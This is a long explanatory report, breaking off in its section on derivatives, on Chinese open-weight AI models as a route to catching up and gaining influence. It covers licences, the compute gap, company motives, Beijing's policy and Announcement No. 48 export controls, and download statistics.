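# Open-weight AI models as China's strategy for catching up and gaining influence

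## What is the argument, and why would labs short of chips give their models away?

Since 2023, Chinese technology companies have published many of their strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models for anyone to download, run and modify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to their best models and keep the models themselves private. The Chinese practice drew the world's attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released a model called R1 that came close to the best American systems and cost little to run. The chipmaker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University survey of the Chinese models.

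Many analysts now see the free releases as a strategy. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese labs cannot easily build more computing capacity than their rivals. The argument is that these labs can attract developers around the world by giving models away, and that China can gain influence through those developers.

### Terms and companies

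A company releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights (also called parameters), the numbers learned in training that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights and computers powerful enough to run the model can use it without the developer's help or knowledge. A closed model stays on its developer's machines, and outsiders use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Providers usually charge for API use by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

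Chinese companies tend to use the term "open source" (开源) loosely for their releases. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition.

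A licence sets out what downloaders may do with the weights. If they train the model further or otherwise modify it, the result is a derivative model. In distillation, a lab trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, so it doesn't need the weights.

Four Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which has financed it. Alibaba, the e-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which came out of Tsinghua University, makes GLM. Alibaba has also invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai.

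Chinese labs have loosened their licences. In 2024 Alibaba restricted the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to research, and DeepSeek's V3 licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. In 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, two standard software licences that let people use, change and resell the models almost without conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is more restrictive, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model. Meinhardt and colleagues see competition as one cause of the loosening, because one lab's permissive licence can put its rivals' restricted models at a disadvantage.

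### The thesis and the people who hold it

The argument that open weights bring influence rests on three claims. Free release has to lead to adoption. Adoption has to lead to dependence, so that people who have built on Qwen or Kimi find it hard to switch, and the models' formats and usual behavior become working standards that others build their tools around. Dependence then has to give Chinese companies or the Chinese state some sway over what users or governments do. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. For example, a startup may build on Qwen and replace it the following month, and even a ministry that runs its software on Kimi for ten years may never defer to Beijing.

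In *China's Overlooked AI Strategy* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that China is using open-weight models to gain influence. Daniels restated the argument a few weeks later in *China's Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (2025). He wrote that models such as R1 and Kimi K2 compete with the best American ones and have fewer barriers to use, while Beijing champions the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries) in talks on AI governance. He concluded that China "appears intent on embedding its technology in the developing world's AI stacks". According to a summary by Eberly in *How China's Global AI Expansion Is Threatening U.S. Tech Dominance*, the *Foreign Affairs* essay also covers the cloud data centres that Alibaba and Huawei are building in Latin America, Southeast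 Asia and Africa, where the open models can run. The models and data centres together would make countries there dependent on Chinese technology.

Agathe Demarais argues in Foreign Policy that cheap, good-enough models may become global standards before Western governments notice, and that better technology may then fail to displace them. On this view, China does not need the latest chips. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng worries that a software supply chain built on Chinese models would weaken America's ability to shape AI.

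In 2026 the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Ng says many governments turned to open weights as a result, because nobody can take them away once downloaded. This complicates the argument that open weights give China influence, because China cannot threaten to withdraw them either. Any remaining leverage must come from things a download does not include, such as the next version, technical support or the cloud on which the model runs.

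### Two feedback loops

The most detailed version of the argument is in *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes one loop that runs through software and another through factories.

The digital loop starts when a lab publishes a model. Other labs and developers download and improve it, which spares them pre-training, the costly first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. They then publish their derivatives and methods. The original lab and its competitors use what works to build better models, which attract more users, who produce more derivatives. For instance, DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen that, by DeepSeek's account, beat OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to caption videos,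 and in late 2025 the adapted model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models.

The physical loop starts when a manufacturer fine-tunes a small version of an open model for one job, such as spotting defects on a production line. Cameras and sensors on the line record data that nobody could scrape from the web. The firm trains the model further on this data, so the model can take on harder work, which yields richer data. Small models connect the two loops because the digital loop supplies them cheaply and they run on modest chips. Luong therefore thinks that US export controls target the wrong loop, or at least only one of the two, since they restrict the chips for training large models and barely affect a factory in Guangdong.

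The evidence for the physical loop is much weaker than for the digital one. Luong's main factory example is a plant in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. This does not show that the plant's data improved any model that other people use. Such data is valuable because it is proprietary, which is also why companies tend not to share it. Luong quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who complained in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was still "fragmented and scattered". The physical loop also runs mostly inside China, so it might explain how the country gets better at making things, but it would do little by itself to give China influence in Nairobi or Jakarta.

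Luong calls it "an open question" whether China's openness reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity", though people who cite the paper are sometimes less careful on this point. The answer depends partly on how large the chip shortage is.

### The compute gap

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI capital investments in 2025, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Luong cites. China's major cloud providers (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud) made less than $40 billion. This ratio of nearly nine to one probably overstates the difference, because the Chinese group leaves out ByteDance. A Bank of America estimate for the whole of China was $98 billion, which lowers the ratio to about three and a half to one.

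The gap between the largest training runs is wider. In Luong's comparison, the largest American run of 2025, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. That is about 33 times as many as the largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which used 1.5 × 10^25.

Chinese labs have got more out of their chips with a design called mixture-of-experts. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into many smaller parts, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them at a time, about 3 percent. By the usual rule of thumb of two operations per active parameter, it needs about 64 billion operations to process a token, while a dense model of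 the same size would need 2 trillion. The design doesn't save memory, because all 1 trillion parameters must still be loaded, so only people with a powerful server can run the model. The table gives the figures that Meinhardt and colleagues collected for four 2025 releases.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | MIT |
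| Qwen3 (largest open version) | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% | MIT |

The French company Mistral used the method before DeepSeek did, and by Luong's account it is now standard among leading models everywhere. It helps explain how Chinese labs got close with few chips, but it gives them no lasting advantage over rivals that also use it and have more hardware.

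### What the companies gain

One explanation for open release is that a lab short of chips may be able to train a model but not serve it to users worldwide. A lab can train a model on a fixed stock of chips over some weeks or months, but the number of chips needed to serve it grows with the number of users. A lab that can't meet that demand may as well publish the weights and let other companies run the model in their data centres.

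Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, reject the chip shortage as a main motive. They point to reports of idle capacity at Chinese cloud providers, and Luong likewise notes that data centres in some of the subsidised regions ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. They also observe that Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese lab, releases the most models, and that Meta published its Llama models without facing any export controls. These are fair points, but they don't quite settle the question. DeepSeek does not control the idle machines in Guizhou and cannot use them to serve customers abroad. When R1 became popular in January 2025, DeepSeek had to suspend new registrations. Kotasthane and colleagues call this a failure of capacity planning, but from the outside such a failure looks much like a shortage. Meta's example shows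 that a company can have other reasons for openness, which is not in dispute. The shortage probably matters most because a lab that could not have served the world's users gives up little API revenue by letting others do it.

The founders talk more about reputation. In a 2024 interview translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "open source is more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earns respect. He held that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only temporarily, and that DeepSeek wanted to reach the technical frontier and build an ecosystem rather than make a quick profit. Backing from a hedge fund made it easier for DeepSeek to take that position. Luong argues that reputation also has commercial value, because a widely downloaded model helps a new lab attract engineers, investors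 and customers, and cites MiniMax, a Shanghai startup with popular open models, whose shares doubled on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in January 2026.

In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that closed models would win because they attract talent and capital. Yang said it "would very likely be irrational" for the owner of a leading model to publish it, though labs that were behind might do so to disrupt the competition. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described openness as partly conviction and partly market tactics. Yang said that publishing a model does not improve the base model but does bring in customers, such as a startup that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese lab 01.AI, says that labs that are behind share their models because they "cannot win on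 a closed-source basis".

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for AI, and therefore for training and inference (running models), which Alibaba's cloud business sells. Its cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Tsai also says that companies that only make models struggle to earn money from open ones. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe them as working through other companies' clouds and, in DeepSeek's case, installing models on site at Chinese public bodies. They consider it unproven that any of this is profitable in the long run.

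Open weights also make trust less of an obstacle. A foreign bank may well refuse to send customer records to an unfamiliar company's servers in China. If it downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the records stay there. Other security concerns remain, but this removes the most obvious one, which a closed Chinese API could not do.

Labs could have all of these motives without a plan from Beijing. In *On China's open source AI trajectory*, published on Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that AI was probably a fringe matter for the central government until R1, and that the companies likely chose openness themselves to catch up with American competitors and win market share quickly.

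### How close the models have come

Chinese labs have caught up partly by working from one another's releases. Many early Chinese models used the architecture of Meta's Llama. R1's smaller versions are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and DeepSeek's form of mixture-of-experts spread quickly. The investor Kevin Xu calls this the "shared artifacts" effect: labs that publish do not each have to pay for the same discoveries. (US officials and companies say that some of the catching up came from distilling American models without permission.)

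Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the remaining gap in days. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

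When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November the gap was 64 days. It grew to 93 simply because 29 days passed without a better open model, so any single figure depends on where in the release cycle one looks. Nor do the figures at release show a steady approach:

| Open model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 130 |
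| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Moonshot AI | 64 |

Other measurements show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The secret tests deserve more weight than they usually get, because a lab cannot tune a model to questions it has never seen.

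The two methods also disagree about the trend. In the LessWrong analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1, but Raschka's method places R1 130 days behind.

All these comparisons use publicly available models. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, so the gap to American companies' in-house models is probably larger. The Chinese open models near the frontier are also often not the ones that are almost free. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 cost about a dollar per task, roughly the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost four cents.

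The thesis could still hold if open models lag closed ones by three or four months, or even ten, because much everyday work doesn't require the newest model. The lag matters more at the top of the market, where, Interconnects argues, the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, leaving open models perpetually behind.

### Baidu opens, Alibaba closes

If openness is a business choice, companies should change their policy when business conditions change, and two have. One is Baidu, the search company, whose chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models. In June 2025 Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the reversal to pressure from the success of permissively licensed rivals, since it is hard to charge for a model when a comparable one is free.

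Alibaba, by contrast, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 as a paid service only. The mixture-of-experts model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, points out that Alibaba had kept the weights of its Max models private until August 2026, when it published those of Qwen3.8-Max. Withholding the weights again after one open release is therefore closer to a return to habit than to the departure from earlier Qwen flagships described in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba has promised weights for smaller Qwen4 models, which fits its older arrangement, in which free small models bring in developers and the largest model earns money.

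Alibaba kept all but one of its largest models closed, which weakens one of the arguments against the chip-shortage explanation. Kotasthane and colleagues reasoned that if scarcity drove openness, the company with the most computing power would keep its models closed, and that Alibaba had not. Alibaba also didn't wait until it had a clear lead, though Yang's 2024 remark might suggest that it would. Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks that Alibaba published, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. Having a cloud business through which to sell the model seems to have been enough for Alibaba to keep it closed.

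Kotasthane and colleagues had forecast in August that around late 2028 China would begin to hold back its most capable models while leaving smaller ones free. Alibaba's release followed that pattern two years early. The decision may have been purely commercial, but Chinese regulators were already consulting Alibaba and other companies by July on whether foreigners should still be able to download their models freely.

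## Is open release a policy of the Chinese state?

The Chinese government has included open source in its technology plans since 2017, years before any Chinese lab had a language model that foreigners wanted to use. None of those plans required companies to publish their models' weights. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on the strongest Chinese models, with lighter treatment for open releases.

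### What the plans commit the state to

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. One of its four basic principles was "open source and openness" (开源开放), by which the drafters meant that companies, universities and research institutes should share code and results. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) points out that the drafters could not have had large language models in mind, because Google researchers had only just published the paper those models are based on.

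The 14th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2021, was the first to mention open source. Planners promised to support open-source communities and improve the law on open-source intellectual property. They also encouraged companies to publish software code and hardware designs but did not require it.

China addressed two later texts mainly to other governments. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it called for AI technology to be available on open-source terms, promised help to developing countries and objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that cut off AI supplies, meaning American export controls. In the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, it proposed cross-border open-source communities and safety guidelines for them. Both texts state diplomatic positions that other governments could not enforce.

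The State Council was more specific in its August 2025 guidelines for "AI+", a programme to expand the use of AI across the economy. It encouraged universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and academics' records, and promised support for open-source projects with international reach. Two months later, in its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), the Communist Party called for fully implementing AI+ and strengthening AI laws and standards.

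The most detailed domestic promises came after DeepSeek's R1 had succeeded, and they leave companies free to keep their models closed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models private. Doing so does not violate any of these plans.

### What Chinese writers want from openness

Chinese writers use the phrase 开源战略 (open-source strategy) for several aims, of which self-reliance is probably closest to the government's own concerns. Gu Lingyun, an AI scholar in Beijing, called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty" at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal in May 2026. An office that depends on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose access overnight. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu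 Lei add that a Chinese closed model would solve only some of these problems, since a Chinese provider can also cut off its customers. A ministry or military that has the weights avoids these risks and can also train the model on classified data.

The same reasoning applies to chips. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's compute, and that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to any model whose weights are public, without a deal with the lab that made it. This could make AI developers less dependent on CUDA, the Nvidia software that most of them use to program its chips. Liang thinks this is already happening fast, though Huawei still can't make enough chips.

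Others see openness as a way to pool research. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Cheung and Wang cite, describes a division of labour in which officials create the conditions, companies do business within them and researchers tackle the hardest problems. The open-source community then connects this work to developers abroad, much as in Luong's digital loop.

Zhang's own interest is in foreign policy. A law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, Zhang describes open models as a "digital public good" for developing countries, and predicts that those that adopt them will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules". Zhang and Xu also argue that open release gets around American restrictions, because US regulators have no good way to stop the spread of weights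 that are already on a public website.

Zhang, a Chinese author, makes nearly the same argument as the American analysts who worry about Chinese influence. But the passage is weak evidence of what the government intends, because Zhang is forecasting how other countries will behave, and Cheung and Wang, who translate the passage, consider it more explicit about the conditions attached than the official documents are.

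### Xi's speech and a new organisation in Shanghai

Xi Jinping gave open source a more prominent endorsement on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". At the same conference, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its stated purpose is to narrow the AI gap between rich and developing countries, and China's state planning agency published an eight-point action plan to go with it.

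Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier to finance projects in developing countries. But they note that a bank approves each loan, whereas anyone can already download Qwen or Kimi. A government therefore doesn't need to join WAICO to get the models. Members might gain help using them, or access to technology that Chinese companies have not published.

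Webster concludes that Xi endorsed openness and control together, and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them, although many people took Xi's sentence as a decision in favour of open weights, whatever the risks. The sentence belonged to the first of four "views" in the speech. Under the second, Xi asked countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability", and he closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis.

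That reading fits the wording better. It also fits the actions of the Ministry of Commerce, which had already begun talking to the companies about limiting foreign access.

### State direction, or approval after the fact?

Luong writes that China "has opted to go all in on an open-source approach to AI", as though the country had made a single decision. Cheung and Wang go further and call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy". They say the state benefits because foreign developers partly make up for China's shortage of compute, Chinese chipmakers get real models to work with, and Chinese technical standards reach the Global South.

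These benefits explain why Beijing would approve of open weights, but they don't show that the government caused the releases, and the order of events suggests that it mostly did not. DeepSeek had little or no direct state support before its success. Webster thinks that R1 probably surprised many Chinese officials too, by showing that the country was less far behind than they had believed. Meinhardt and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, five years after the government published its plan for AI, Chinese commentators were asking why the breakthrough had not come in China.

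MERICS (2025), a German research institute that studies China, describes chips as a top priority for the state, while models and applications get an "enabling environment" but less direct support. Chinese labs still benefited from this environment. MERICS mentions the protected home market they grew up in, and a lab that didn't have to compete with ChatGPT at home had more room to experiment.

Z.ai (Zhipu) kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then changed course. Li Zixuan, its director of product, told ChinaTalk that R1, a competitor's model, persuaded the company's leaders that they could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from it. Alibaba's staff were still arguing about open release in January 2026, according to Chinese press reports that Cheung and Wang cite. The technical team wanted to publish everything, while management wanted API revenue. They probably would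 not have been arguing about this if Beijing had already ordered open release.

On this evidence, the companies chose openness and the state praised it afterwards. But the state also chose to let the releases continue. As Webster notes, the government could certainly have stopped them, by law or otherwise, so officials must have judged that DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 carried an acceptable risk. Up to the summer of 2026, the state's policy was closer to permission than direction.

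### What worries Beijing about open weights

A lab cannot recall weights once it has published them. Others modify the files and pass them on, and neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they end up. Gu raised this problem at the May roundtable. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that companies may not publish, including any that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems.

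Webster doubts that the Communist Party worries most about dissidents using open models, although foreign observers often expect it to. Officials already check the identity of internet users and monitor the large platforms, so anyone who used a model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through channels that the state watches. Labs also build some political limits into the weights, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster finds it more plausible that Beijing would change its mind about open release because of a model good enough at hacking to threaten Chinese interests.

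A senior engineer at Zhipu was less worried, telling Cheung and Wang that few people have the computers to use the largest models dangerously, and that the United States, which does, already has better models. This is more reassuring about the American government than about criminals, who can rent computing power by the hour or use a smaller model.

At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed a three-level scheme. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would, in principle, not publish technology that bears on national security. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining similar ideas to the public.

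Chinese officials began talks with AI companies in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's newsletter article *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks and the state planning agency took part. The talks were still going on when the article was written and had not reached a decision. Reuters reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Officials at those meetings also raised the idea of treating the theft or leakage of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

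### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It also orders exporters of those technologies to register with the Ministry of Commerce in the meantime. Press coverage tends to conflate the two measures.

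Only the registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement, and it applies until the revised catalogue comes into force, according to the text published by 商务部 (2026) (the Ministry of Commerce). Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner, and in any other case that the ministry specifies. They must report the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the expected price. They must also register exports already under way.

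The draft catalogue would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries took about a year and about six months to finalise their previous two draft revisions, so a final version within weeks of that date would be unusually quick.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗 (South Reviews), sets out the draft's thresholds. It would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

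- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The compute threshold is high by Chinese standards. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which Luong estimates was the largest Chinese training run of 2025, used about a seventh of that amount. More models meet the size and ranking criteria. 荣 counts Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0 as over 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would also restrict models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and ban the export of those trained on the more sensitive "core data".

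A restricted model could still reach foreigners in most of the usual ways. The commerce ministry's spokesperson discussed these in a published Q&A, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
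| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Other local deployment abroad | Export licence required |

An automatic licence is close to a formality. The ministry describes it as 即报即出, roughly meaning that a company can export as soon as it has filed. This is much less strict than Chen's proposal, which would have required a security assessment for the strongest open models. Oddly, a company needs an ordinary licence to install an unpublished model on one foreign bank's servers, but gets an automatic one if it releases the model to the whole world.

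The oddity makes more sense if the ministry's main worry was Chinese companies selling their technology or moving it abroad. 荣 traces the rules partly to Manus, a startup that built an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) in China and then moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, the kind of change of owner that the registration duty covers. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and by August Manus had announced it was independent again.

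The ministry also gave hacking as a reason. The draft would ban exports of technology for writing malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. A strong general-purpose model can do some of both, so the draft's effect on such models will depend largely on whether officials treat them as hacking technology.

The spokesperson also promised extra help with exports for cooperation among WAICO members. This promise would have been worth little while Chinese technology was freely exportable, but under the new controls Beijing has something to offer countries that join.

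DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reported on 22 October that Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account, presented this as proof that the rules set a boundary without closing off China's models. The account has an interest in saying so, but MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day. The registration covers the open release and foreign licensing of several models, including some that MiniMax had not yet published. So a company can register an open release as an export, even before the model is out.

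A startup founder quoted in 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) welcomed the precedent. The founder said smaller companies had previously guessed where the limits were and had held back abroad to be safe.

### Would the draft cover Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the registration duty began and before the comment period ended. The model very probably meets at least one of the draft's thresholds. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE. K3.1 Pro would have to be 29 percent smaller to fall below the parameter threshold, and a minor update seldom shrinks a model that much.

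Its rank supports the same conclusion. Independent evaluators placed K3 third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, and K3.1 Pro was the best open model on Raschka's list in December. The answer could still depend on whether officials count model families or individual versions, because separate entries for every version of Claude and GPT would quickly fill the ten places.

Exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. If Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro was on it, the company had to register before 4 November, because an open licence allows people abroad to use the model. The registration form is poorly suited to open releases, because it has fields for a recipient and a country, and an open release has no particular recipient or country.

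Under the draft's terms, the catalogue will not cover the published weights of K3.1 Pro when it takes effect, because they are already in the public domain. If Moonshot had waited until then to publish them, it would have needed a licence but would have received one automatically, so foreigners could have downloaded the model either way.

The exemption covers only what Moonshot has made public. The company would still need a licence to sell a foreign partner any restricted training methods it has not published. If it kept its next model private, it could sell API access without a licence but would need one to install the model on a foreign customer's machines.

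The draft therefore would not stop a release like K3.1 Pro, but it would give the ministry advance notice of each such release and a licensing procedure that it could tighten later. The spokesperson said the ministries will keep adjusting the catalogue. If they decided a future Kimi model was too dangerous to publish, they could withdraw the automatic licence for models of its kind, though they could do nothing about weights already downloaded.

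## How widely are the models used, and what influence has that brought?

Nobody knows how many people use Chinese open models. Anyone who has the weights can run them without telling the developer, and Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central data source covers all of this use. Analysts rely instead on three partial counts: downloads from Hugging Face, derivatives published there, and tokens sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese models lead on all three. American companies still seem to be ahead on revenue, and on consumer use in most rich countries.

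### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, explains that Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A program that tests software may request the same model every time a programmer changes the code, adding one download each time. A bank that downloads Qwen once and runs it for 50,000 employees adds only one. Hugging Face cannot count copies that cloud companies pass on to customers, or downloads from other sites such as China's ModelScope.

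Published estimates of China's lead over the United States vary. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 percent over twelve months in its spring report, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5 percent for the same period. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a wider Chinese lead among popular new models.

| What the count covers | Chinese | American | Source |
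|---|---|---|---|
| All downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Hugging Face's count, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | Hugging Face, daily.dev |
| Popular new models | 44% | 28% | The Decoder |
| Leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Lambert and Brand |

The first two rows almost certainly cover different sets of models, so they don't show that the Chinese share jumped from 17 to 41 percent within months. Chinese and American developers together had 33 percent of the downloads in the first count and 78 percent in the second, while the ratio of Chinese to American downloads hardly moved, from 1.08 to 1.12. Lambert and Brand's figures are better evidence of a trend because they follow one list of models. On that list, cumulative Chinese downloads rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion in the year to March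 2026, and American downloads rose from 177 million to 723 million.

In August 2026 Alibaba announced 3 billion downloads of Qwen. Fortune (2026) reported this as a six-month total and compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. However, CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article republished by China's trade promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* does the same. The Google and Meta numbers count only Hugging Face downloads from January to July. Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads there in the same period, almost five times Google's total and nine times Meta's.

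Most of these downloads are of very small models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of Hugging Face's August report, attributes 83 percent of all-time downloads to models with under 1 billion parameters and 1 percent to those above 100 billion. People and programs downloaded all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps search engines compare texts, 1.55 billion times in seven months. A high download count therefore does not by itself show that a model's makers have geopolitical influence.

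Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of similar size and age. By that measure, two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the typical downloads for their class, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than is typical for theirs. The large Chinese models that get the most attention abroad are less dominant than Qwen's totals suggest.

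### Derivatives

Chinese models were the base for 63 percent of the new derivatives published on Hugging Face in September 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Lambert and Brand put the share at 70 percent by February 2026, and Qwen accounted for nearly all of that share.

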